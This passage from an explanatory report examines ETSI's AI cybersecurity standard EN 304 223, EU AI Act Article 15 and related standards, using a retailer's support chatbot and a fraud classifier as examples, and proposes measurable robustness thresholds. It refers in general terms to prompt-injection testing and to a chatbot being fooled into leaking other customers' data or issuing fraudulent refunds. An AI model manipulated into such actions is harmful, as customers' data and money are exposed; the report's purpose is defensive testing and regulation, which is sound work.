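2. The retailer compares the function with its list of tasks. Product advice and order tracking use the shop's own data, so web search is unneeded.
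3. A programmer switches search off in every request or, better, obtains a credential that doesn't allow it.
4. The script runs again on the main model, the spare model and each app.
5. Staff repeat the injection tests and the fixed customer questions, because the provider may have retrained the model to use search, which could change its answers even with search off.
6. The retailer records what changed, what it decided and which tests it ran.

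If the provider offers no switch, the retailer could stay on an older version of the interface, but the standard doesn't require the provider to keep one. Without an older version, the retailer would have to disconnect the order lookup until it found another provider. Even with a nightly script, the new function could be open for almost a day, so advance notice is worth asking for in the contract.

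### How an assessor could judge conformity

An outside assessor needs agreed tests as well as the retailer's own records. ETSI is planning a specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a British service that distributes government news, carried a report that the specification was still in development. EN 304 223 lists it only as an informative reference, so an organisation can conform to the standard without following the specification. Until assessors have an agreed method, two of them could ask the same retailer for quite different evidence.

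ETSI's testing report fills some of the gap for the fraud classifier. It covers how to create test cases, decide whether each has passed, and choose when to stop testing. Most of the attack methods it lists come from research on image classifiers, so the company would have to adapt them to payments. The report helps the retailer less because it covers a machine-learning component and explicitly leaves out its integration with the rest of the system, so it doesn't address whether a fooled chatbot can reach the customer database.

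One-off audits also go out of date as quickly as other tests. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, describes another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, which sets out continuous assessment to replace them. This suits a chatbot whose provider can change the model at any time, as long as the automatic checks include more than a fixed set of attacks.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets similar legal requirements, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. These requirements largely overlap with ETSI's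 three dangers, but Article 15 has no separate rule on unneeded functions.

Neither running example is likely to fall under Article 15. A shop's support chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. If the fraud detection company reused its model to decide who gets a loan, Article 15 would probably apply.

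These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* explains. When the European Commission proposed the delay, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. A legal consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) said in October 2026 that member states were still setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

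A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. EN 304 223 probably gives no such presumption, since its Estonian catalogue entry lists no related regulation. Two other standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act. CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), or prEN 18282, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The draft was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

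To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they will skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. The first version could therefore be published with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process.

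In the meantime, companies can use a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). The agency asks companies to list their system's assets, identify each asset's vulnerabilities, add controls and periodically review whether the controls work. It also warns against treating the guide's catalogue of threats as complete, which would be a mistake similar to relying on a fixed set of attacks.

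### Whether anyone can fail to "withstand"

Critics can reasonably object that provision 5.1.2-2 is neither clear nor testable, although Hall, writing for the UK's technology ministry in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, says the standard provides "clear, testable requirements". The provision sets no threshold for "withstand", so a developer could claim to comply after almost any test result, and an assessor would have no figure to disprove the claim.

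The standard's wording on risk partly answers the objection that it sets no numerical threshold. Provision 5.1.3-4 covers the higher risk that remains after controls, and System Operators must choose those controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3), so each organisation sets its own threshold. A retailer can fail in at least three ways: by never deciding what risk it would tolerate, by never testing, or by going ahead after tests showed more risk than it had accepted. If its chatbot keeps issuing refunds when the fraud check is down because nobody considered that case, the lack of a numerical threshold does not excuse the failure.

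But the reply leaves a weakness, because a careless company can declare a high tolerance and pass with a chatbot that a careful company would reject, even though customers bear much of the harm when their addresses leak. Setting the same tolerance for everyone would be worse in other ways, because a rate that is tolerable in a chatbot that only recommends tables may be far too high in one that pays refunds.

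A measurable version would make each organisation publish its threshold and say how it tested. For attacks, it would have to specify what the attackers know, how long they have, which harm counts, and the highest acceptable success rate with a level of confidence. The retailer's version might look like this:

| Part | Measurable requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten independent testers who know the defences get no other customer's data in a day each, and no more than £500 in refunds between them |
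| Unexpected inputs | None of 1,650 malformed tool calls changes an order |
| Failure | Refunds stop within one minute of any failure on a written list |
| Unneeded functions | No request with an image or a web search leaves the system by any known route |
| Retesting | Results expire after a change of model, tool or permission, and in any case after six months |

The retailer can derive an acceptable success rate from the losses it can bear. Suppose it expects 2,000 attempts at refund fraud a year, each success costs £500, and it accepts an average loss of £1,000 a year:

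*p* = 1,000 / (2,000 × 500) = 0.1%

About 3,000 independent attempts must all fail to support that figure with 95% confidence. If a lower limit on refunds reduces the cost of each success to £50, the acceptable rate rises to 1% and 300 attempts are enough. Limiting the damage therefore makes the requirement easier to meet and to test. Stolen addresses are harder to value in money, and the retailer shouldn't be the only one to decide what they are worth.

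Figures like these belong in a document that ETSI can revise quickly. Injection rates for the leading models fell so fast between 2025 and 2026 that a threshold based on the earlier results would already be too lenient. ETSI (2026) has promised more prescriptive specifications for generative AI in another report, TR 104 159, but the subjects announced for that report are mainly deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright. TS 104 216 would be a better place for attack budgets, confidence levels and expiry dates.
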